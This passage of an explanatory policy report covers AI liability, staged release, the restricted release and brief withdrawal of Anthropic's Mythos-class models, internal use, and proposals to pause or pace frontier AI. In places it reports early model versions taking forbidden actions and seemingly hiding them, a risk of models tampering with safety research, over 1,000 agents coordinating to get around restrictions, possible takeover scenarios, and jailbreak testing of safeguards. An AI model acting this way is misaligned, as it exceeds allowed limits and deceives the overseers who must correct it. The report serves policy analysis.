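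Other proposals would widen liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply strict liability to defective AI products, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Senators of both parties have also called for criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass before January.

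States could act without Congress. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the responsible companies. Trout would rather put all the liability on developers, since they can prevent the harm most cheaply.

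Fines for breaking a safety law are a poor substitute for liability because they don't grow with the harm. A federal draft from June 2026 would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A single violation lasting six months would cost the developer at most about $180 million, less than a tenth of the $2 billion that the developer in the example gains by releasing early.

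The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), recent incidents have renewed calls for a replacement and raised the question of who should pay when a model does harm during testing before its release.

Americans are already suing AI developers under existing law. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and claimed negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. State attorneys general have since sued the company too.

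These lawsuits against OpenAI could give the company a strong reason to protect its users. They involve a released product, harm that has already happened and a company that can pay. They will be much less useful for predicting how courts would treat a catastrophe caused by a model that no customer had used.

### Harms that courts cannot repair

Courts can make a developer pay for an accident, and the threat of paying can prevent other accidents. A lawsuit can also make internal documents public, and a judgment about a small accident can alert every developer to the risk of a larger one. But damages can't bring back the dead, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. As Trout points out, the government couldn't honour an indemnity then either, so for that risk, the fee developers pay for the indemnity is useful only because it encourages caution beforehand.

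The threat of damages also adds little deterrence when developers already face the danger themselves. Someone who builds a system they think might kill them is unlikely to stop because their company might also go bankrupt.

Judges can sometimes prevent harm by issuing an injunction, an order to stop. But in American federal courts, a person asking for a preliminary injunction normally has to show that irreparable harm is likely. A 2% chance of disaster would probably not be enough, even though the expected harm in the example is $20 billion. The person would also have to know about the danger in time, and a developer can use a new model internally for months before the public learns of it.

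## Releasing a system in stages

Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, and a tax on expected harm needs a good estimate of that harm. When nobody has a good estimate, a regulator can let a few people use a model and watch what happens. Staged deployment means releasing a system to successively wider groups, with each step depending on the results of the last.

| Stage | Users | What it can reveal | What nobody can undo |
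|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour in real work | Theft of the weights, or damage by the model |
| Selected partners | Vetted organisations | How the model performs on other people's systems | What the partners have learned |
| Monitored paid access | Customers whose requests the developer records | Misuse and ways around the safeguards | Harm before the developer notices, or copying of the model's abilities |
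| General access | Almost anyone, through the developer's servers | Rare failures and effects on society | The same harms on a larger scale |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | What people do once they can remove the safeguards | The release itself |

In the first four stages, the model runs on servers that the developer controls or can cut off, so the developer can withdraw it. But a criminal who has used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software will still know about the flaw after the model is withdrawn. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model because other people have copies.

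A good result at one stage is sometimes weak evidence about the next. Vetted partners have little reason to attack a model's safeguards, so a developer that finds no problems in a trial with fifty banks has learned very little about what criminals could do with the model.

### A test first, then a decision

Instead of a tax, Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a policy in which the regulator makes two decisions. It first chooses between full release and a limited trial, called a beta test. After a test, it either allows wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

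The regulator should permit full release immediately if

*u* − *i* ≥ (*N* + *χ*)*e*.

Here *u* is what the system is worth to a user, *i* is the expected harm to the user from their own use, and *e* is the expected harm to every other person from one more user. *N* is the number of people, and *χ* is the developer's exposure to the harm. The left side is the net benefit of adding a user, and the right side is the expected harm to everyone else.

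Suppose the net benefit is 10 per user in each of two equally weighted periods. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is harmless and a 20% chance that each user causes 150 in harm to others. The expected harm of 30 per user exceeds the benefit, so the regulator requires a test.

Each tester has an expected net cost of 20. On the other hand, there is an 80% chance that the system is harmless, and proof of this would let everyone gain 10 in the second period, so the information is worth 8 per person. If the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of the population in the test, *m*, the regulator should choose *m* to maximise

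8√*m* − 20*m*.

The best test covers 4% of the population. It has a 20% chance of revealing the truth, and its expected net gain is 0.8 per person.

The regulator allows full release if the test shows that the system is harmless and orders a withdrawal if it shows harm. Usually the test reveals nothing, and the regulator must also order a withdrawal then, because it still expects 30 of harm per user. A real regulator could run a second test, but the model has only two periods.

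Under a tax on actual harm, a developer that put the chance of harm at just under 14% would test on 16% of the population. By the regulator's estimates, the expected harm from such a large test would cancel its whole benefit. A developer that put the chance below about 7% would skip the test and release the system to everyone. If the regulator caps the test at 4%, both developers test on exactly 4%, because both want more users than the cap allows. The regulator doesn't need to know what either developer believes, or whether it could pay for a disaster.

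The result holds only if developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, since a more pessimistic developer might test on fewer people than the cap allows. Everyone must also see the test results. A developer that could hide a bad result would defeat the purpose of the second decision, so the regulator needs its own access to the data.

The first release must also be reversible. If it isn't, a test can't help, and the regulator should allow only systems whose expected benefits already exceed their expected harms. It would refuse the system in the example. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to do the useful testing while the weights are still private.

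The mechanism also works when users overlook harm to themselves, such as losing the habit of thinking through problems. These users pay more for the system than it is worth to them, which gives the developer even more reason to release it widely. The regulator can correct for this by counting the harm that users ignore, although a short test may miss harm that takes years to appear.

Regulators already use something similar in other industries. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a limited number of customers under official supervision. Guerreiro and colleagues report that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015 and that more than 50 regulators have followed. American and German transport authorities run comparable programmes for self-driving cars. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI, but companies choose whether to take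 part. A confident developer can therefore skip the test, although in the model overconfident developers need it most.

### When the developer learns in private

A regulator may not know what a developer could learn as it expands a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that performs best in the worst case, across everything the developer might learn. Expansion can mean more users or larger models, and the paper assumes nobody can reverse it.

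They recommend a fixed fee for taking part, no charge for further expansions, and a hard limit on scale. A charge that rose with each expansion might make a developer abandon a good technology to save money. Without such a charge, the developer stops early only if it gets bad news. Developers in the model always want to go further than society does, so society would also want to stop at that point.

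The hard limit is for developers that get no bad news. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 50% chance of causing a visible accident at each expansion. After two expansions without an accident, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to 2.7%. A developer that would lose five times as much from a disaster as it gains from success would continue whenever that chance is below about 17%. If society would lose fifty times as much as it gains, the next expansion is worthwhile for society only when the chance is below about 2%. The developer would therefore continue when society would be better off if it stopped, even though the lack of accidents is real evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, such growing but weak optimism can in some cases lead to unlimited losses.

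If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the limit as its beliefs change. In the example, independent tests that lowered the regulator's estimate to 1% would justify a higher limit, and an accident with a similar system might justify a lower one. The developer's confidence shouldn't affect the limit, since the regulator can't tell whether that confidence is based on good evidence.

This protects the public from overly optimistic developers, but it also holds back developers whose optimism is justified. A regulator with few experts will learn slowly and keep its limits tight for longer than necessary, so Koh and Sanguanmoo stress the importance of expertise in regulation. The worst case is a demanding standard, and a government that thought it unlikely might reasonably accept a looser limit.

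### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to adopt AI slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for gradual adoption because society learns about the risk of disaster over time. Joshua Gans argues that learning can be a reason for faster adoption, because people discover a technology's harms by using it.

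Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's model differ mainly in whether they assume that learning depends on use. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, as Koh and Sanguanmoo describe it, information arrives at the same rate regardless of what society decides, so society can wait and learn about the technology without being exposed to its risks. In Gans's model, a society that doesn't use the technology learns nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Gans's argument for speed also requires that society can reverse its decision.

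In the beta test example, a 4% trial gave a 20% chance of learning the truth and a net gain of 0.8 per person. If society had the same chance of learning by waiting, the gain would be 1.6, because nobody would take the risk. If society could learn only through use, waiting would gain nothing and the trial would be the best choice.

Each assumption fits some of the risks from AI. Researchers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into computers. They are much less likely to find out there how many people will try to misuse it, or how years of relying on it will affect people's skills. Acemoglu and Lensman's case is therefore stronger for dangerous abilities, and Gans's is stronger for misuse and social effects, as long as the developer can still withdraw the model.

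Waiting can also reduce harm directly by giving people time to prepare. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for restricting a model in 2026.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. In testing, the model had, without human help, found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers and defenders could both use this ability, so Anthropic decided to give defenders a head start.

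Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model, states that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks the policy covers to be low. The most prominent staged release of the year was therefore voluntary. Willison (2026) supported the decision on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

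The programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, as listed in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

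After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Anthropic model had helped it find in an earlier version. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

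The trial also showed that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. A head start helps defenders much less if they can't use it to repair their software. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by May 22, only 75 had patches, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a later count of 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported. These figures probably understate progress a little, since many flaws were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get to fix them.

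On June 2, Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company added that it did not yet have the safeguards needed for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

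One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Vetted users got a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now described its safeguards as robust enough for public release. They included separate AI systems, called classifiers, that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, and a rule that Anthropic would keep records of all use for 30 days. Outside testers had searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, had made some progress towards one in a short test.

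In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, so the work may have been finished that week. But nobody had published a standard for the safeguards to meet, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or the company had become more willing to accept the risk. A regulator running the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' mechanism would have had to make the release decision itself.

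### Withdrawing a public model

The general release lasted three days. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 12, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either version because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, since every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also increased refusals of harmless requests. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration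 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The episode shows that a developer that controls access to a model can withdraw it within hours, even if it is very popular. It also shows the limits of the earlier trial, Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as the kind of beta test their theory predicts. The trial provided a lot of information about the model's abilities but little evidence about whether the public version's safeguards would hold, because the partners were defenders using a version meant for them. Anthropic got that evidence from specialist testers and then from the public release.

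Anthropic later loosened the safeguards. In August, it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With the new models released in September, some users saw roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, who said his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend loosening a limit as evidence accumulates, but in their model the limit depends on the regulator's beliefs. Anthropic loosened its own limits while it was losing customers.

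### Who gained from early access

Project Glasswing gave its members early access to the strongest model for finding software flaws, which their competitors couldn't buy. A member bank could find flaws in its software months before a rival bank without access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early experience with the model was probably worth even more to them. Palo Alto's first release after joining contained over five times as many patches as usual. Those patches also protected its customers, so much of the commercial gain also benefited the public.

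Amazon, Google and Microsoft benefited both from using the model and from offering it through their cloud services. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic. But Google builds competing frontier models, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic chose partners only to strengthen its own position.

During the trial, Anthropic charged members $25 for each million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Fable 5 later cost $10 and $50, or 60% less. However, Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use, so the trial may have earned it little money directly. It probably benefited more from forming close relationships with many of the world's biggest software buyers.

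Guerreiro and colleagues' model can't show who should get early access, because everyone in it is identical. A regulator that limited a test to 4% of the population would still have to decide who was included. If the developer chooses, it can favour its investors and best customers. Publishing the criteria and letting any qualified organisation apply would reduce this problem. Anthropic said in June that it planned to let cybersecurity organisations apply for access to Mythos 5.

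### Use inside the company

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced the restricted release and fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff access, its first such review, and the model passed. Anthropic later found oversights in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and trusting its monitoring too much. In rare cases, early versions had also taken forbidden actions and seemed to hide them.

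A rule that covers only public release would not have applied to any of this. The two-stage mechanism has the same gap because it measures exposure by the number of users. In a country of 300 million people, the 4% test in the example would allow 12 million users, many times more than a developer's entire staff.

The number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is when an AI company uses it internally. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview considers a model that uses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. A model that did this while helping to build its successor could do more lasting damage than a million people making everyday requests. Anthropic judged the risk of such tampering to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet compress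 two years of AI progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been about any previous model.

Staged release could even encourage internal use. Suppose the developer from the first section, which has 100,000 chips, had set aside 10,000 to serve a new model to customers. If a regulator delays the release, the developer can move those chips to capability research, increasing the number used there from 60,000 to 70,000. It can also use the delayed model to help with that research. Lost sales would eventually leave it with less money for chips, but a rich company could carry on for a long time. The release would look cautious to the public while the developer's internal models moved further ahead of its public ones.

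Regulators could close part of this gap by treating internal use as the first regulated stage. A developer might have to pass a review before its staff could use a model widely, as Anthropic chose to do, and show the results to someone outside the company. Legislators would need to define where testing ends and use begins, because a developer has to run a model to test it. They would also need to limit both what the model may do and how many people may use it. For example, the rules might let a new model answer employees' questions in its first month but not change the code that trains its successor.

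## Pausing the training of more powerful systems

Rules on release leave a developer free to keep training stronger models for its own use. A pause would prevent this by barring developers, for a limited time, from training or improving models above a stated level. People also use "pause" for permanent bans, slowdowns, and halts that begin when a model fails a safety test, but these policies differ in what they stop and how they end.

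| Policy | What stops | Who decides | What ends it | What developers may still use compute for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All training above a stated level | A government, or developers acting together | A date, or a condition such as finished safety rules | Serving existing models, and perhaps safety research |
| Permanent ban | All work on a prohibited kind of system | A legislature, or governments by treaty | Only a change in the law | Anything short of the prohibited system |
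| Slowdown | Progress above a chosen speed | A government, or developers acting together | Evidence that safety has caught up | All the usual work, within limits |
| Test-triggered halt | Work on a model that fails a test, and on similar models | Whoever sets the pass mark | Evidence that the model is safe enough | Other models, and studying the one that failed |

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a simple way to enforce a pause. The government would require frontier developers to use their compute only to serve outside customers. The developer in the first section, which had 100,000 chips, would move 60,000 from capability research and 5,000 from safety research to serving customers. It could then serve almost three times as many requests as before, and any chips its customers didn't need would stand idle. The group sees this as a temporary measure until the government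 has rules that let training resume.

### Calls for a pause since 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. No major developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

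A six-month pause ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned. Later in 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that test results should determine when a pause starts and ends. If a model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop training it, withhold it from users and restrict access to similar models already in use. Other developers would hear about the failure and stop work on similar models, and nobody would publish related research. The developers would resume once they had studied the danger, added protections and met a safety threshold.

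A developer that reports a danger loses less ground under this scheme than it would by stopping alone, because its rivals stop too. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or the law. They leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, and which models count as similar. Both questions would be hard to settle during a race, since each developer would want a definition that exempted its own models.

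The discovery that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws was close to the situation Alaga and Schuett had in mind, because their list of dangerous abilities includes finding such flaws. Anthropic restricted access to the model but kept developing new ones, and no other company had a duty to stop.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released another statement, this time calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. Since the statement includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, it amounts to a pause of unknown length.

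In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to explicitly ask for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, Axios reports. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow automated AI development. The Decoder points out that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow development, not for a pause, and that they disagreed among themselves.

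In a September letter to the labs, the lead sponsors of the three state laws on frontier AI said that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg asking them to pause immediately, and quoted their companies' own safety pledges (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). In September, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI".

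The pause would last until a new federal department was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). People who broke the rules could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

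*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, doesn't define "advanced AI", so developers can't tell from it which training runs would have to stop. One part of its definition of superintelligence is very broad, covering any system that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that this describes models already on sale, and the department would then have to supervise their destruction. The other part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what most people who worry about superintelligence fear.

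Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders repeated his call in a Senate speech in early December, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry". Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. But Congress has struggled to agree on much weaker measures, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

### Amodei's three-step plan

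Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
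2. **Coordination between democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements raise legal problems.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

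Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay. The steps need not happen strictly in this order, but it makes sense to start with evaluators. As the models of competition discussed earlier show, a company can slow down more safely if it will soon find out when a rival has sped up.

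The plan doesn't specify how much time is enough. An evaluator can confirm that a company spent six months on testing, but someone still has to decide whether to require six months or two years.

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. This doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's request in June, since a company can want the world to be able to pause without wanting a pause now. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the company's own leaders would make that judgment.

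### The case for a pause

Most arguments for a pause rest on four premises:

1. AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable.
2. Safety researchers need more time to deal with the danger.
3. People would use the extra time well.
4. Governments could enforce the pause.

Even if all four are true, the benefits of a pause must still outweigh its costs.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best recent evidence that more capable AI systems are more dangerous. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei argues that equally misaligned, more capable agents could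 have caused a catastrophe. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In Amodei's argument, misalignment stays constant while capability grows. But better training could reduce misalignment, and more capable models also help defenders, as members of Project Glasswing found when they used one to repair their software. So the danger increases only if capabilities grow faster than protections. Amodei thinks this has been happening since about the summer of 2026, when AI began to speed up its own development considerably. A pause would give protections time to catch up, but it wouldn't by itself make the models already in use safer.

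### What researchers could do with more time

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded to Sanders by asking, "Pause to do what?" Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that he also thinks a halt could increase the risk of an AI takeover.

Amodei thinks Patel's question was a good objection in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He finds current models far more informative, and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

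The main uncertainty is whether safety researchers are short of time or models worth studying. If they learn most from each new generation of models, they will learn much less in the second year of a pause than in the first. The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late in AI development, when systems are more dangerous but also more useful as research assistants. If so, a government that can sustain only one year of delay might waste it by starting too early.

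But waiting for the perfect moment is risky too. The government might change its mind, or people might not agree that AI had reached the critical level until after AI had passed it. Members of the AI Futures Project were confident that strict measures should be in place by roughly the point when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. In the weeks after the employees' July letter, the members disagreed about whether to begin strict measures immediately, though all wanted to try a moderate version.

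To illustrate what regulation might achieve, the group supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation that still kept the United States ahead of China might cut this to about 40%. Both numbers are guesses. The 40% is for regulation that lets research continue when it is safe, which the group prefers to a long pause.

A pause that required developers to use every chip for customers would also prevent safety researchers inside the companies from running experiments. The AI Futures Project would like to let this research continue, but acknowledges that a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A pause that banned both would mainly give governments time to write rules and companies time to protect their models from theft.

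Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would continue until the new department finished its rules. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to help it finish, and perhaps to press for weak rules. People who opposed AI altogether would have a reason to delay the rules.

### Enforcing a pause at home

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could begin limiting the pace of AI development at American companies with almost no preparation. A rule that allows no frontier training is easier to check than one that allows some. Auditors would only need to confirm that chips were serving real customers, and employees could report violations.

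There would still be loopholes. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the pause and save it for later. It could also sell AI services to a friendly firm that uses them to produce training data, then buy that data. The group would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

Better methods are harder to control than large training runs. During a pause, engineers could keep making models cheaper to run, and researchers could develop ideas to test later. Academics and foreign companies could publish discoveries that American developers would use as soon as the pause ended. A pause defined by a compute threshold would also miss more capable models trained with compute below the threshold. Banning all improvement of frontier models would prevent this, but the regulator would have to monitor much smaller experiments.

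### The jump after a pause

Developers could also stockpile chips during a pause and use them all at once afterwards. Suppose that during a one-year pause a company doubles its stock of chips, and better methods let it do three times as much training with each chip. Its first training run after the pause could then be effectively six times as large as its last. Without the pause, its training runs might have grown by the same amount in three steps of about 1.8 times each, and researchers could have studied the two intermediate models.

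A badly designed pause could therefore make AI more dangerous by replacing several small steps with one large one. The government could avoid this by limiting the size of the first training runs after the pause. Cutting off compute for experiments during the pause would also help, because researchers would find fewer improvements to their methods. If methods didn't improve at all, the jump in this example would be twofold instead of sixfold.

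An international pause might last much longer and leave countries with far more unused computing power. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder" because AI could advance extremely quickly if the agreement collapsed. Its plan for an international agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this danger.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of even one year would mean many more deaths.

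About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, getting it a year later would lead to 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year pause would save as many lives on average if it lowered the probability of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, the pause would need to remove only a twenty-fifth of that risk to make up for the deaths caused by the delay.

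That is a low bar, even without counting future generations. But if a pause raised the chance of extinction even slightly, perhaps by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, people would lose the medical benefits and also be in more danger.

A pause on training wouldn't take existing models away from doctors and scientists. If developers had to use all their chips to serve customers, medical researchers could probably get more AI help at a lower price, but they would miss discoveries that require a more capable model. Businesses could also keep benefiting from existing models, which they are still learning to use. The developers and their investors would probably bear much of the immediate financial loss.

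### Whether China would overtake

The most common objection to an American pause is that China would keep going. Amodei fears that authoritarian states could build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic has argued that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 through measures such as export controls on chips and restrictions on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). It thinks the alternative may be a close race with the Chinese Communist Party, and it considers such a race destabilizing. A large lead would also make it easier for American companies to slow down later.

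The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies paused. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. If they could keep up their current speed without American help, an eight-month pause would erase the lead.

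These estimates imply that Chinese developers working alone would advance at between a third and two thirds of their current speed. If the United States began a six-month pause with a six-month lead, it would have about three months of lead left at the end. That might be enough for it to resume training before China overtook it, provided American officials knew how advanced China's unreleased models were.

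American companies also can't yet protect their models against a determined foreign government. If Chinese spies stole a superhuman model a month after an American company trained it, the American lead would be one month, however far ahead the company had been. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capability research while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. This is a good reason to slow down only if companies use the time to secure their models, because a pause without better security would just postpone the theft.

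The reply depends heavily on the one-year estimate. China might put much more money and talent into AI if it saw a chance to overtake, or its researchers might need American discoveries less than the group thinks. Export controls would make the estimate more reliable by limiting how fast China could advance with its own chips, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep them while seeking an agreement.

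A pause by one country also leaves everyone exposed to accidents in the other. If Chinese developers lost control of a powerful system, that system could harm Americans too. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

### Checking an agreement with China

Each government would want proof that the other had stopped. A country has far more ways to cheat than a company, because it controls its territory and may be able to tamper with equipment or hide whole data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside companies would be enough for an American pause, but that an international one would need checks built into the hardware. For example, inspectors could install devices that monitor the traffic between chips, or governments could convert data centres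 so that they can run models but not train them.

These tools need more development. If the United States and China agreed to pause before the tools were ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips. Customers would then lose the models they already use, so this would cost much more than a pause that let developers keep running those models. Inspectors might also see commercial or military secrets, which neither government would welcome.

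The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, after the two leaders met in Washington, their governments formally announced the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical.

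The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before another meeting between the US and Chinese leaders planned for November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release. But neither country had promised to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

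Even the incident channel was still vague in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If the channel works, officials will at least learn whether the other side reports its accidents honestly. They would need some trust in that honesty before letting foreign inspectors into their data centres.

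## Limiting the speed of scaling

A speed limit caps how much a developer can scale up in a given period, so AI keeps advancing in smaller steps and nobody has to decide in advance how far it should go. A pause holds AI at one level, and developers may jump ahead when it ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers choosing a speed to stopping and restarting, but complains that no one knows how to implement the idea. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

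### What a cap costs and saves

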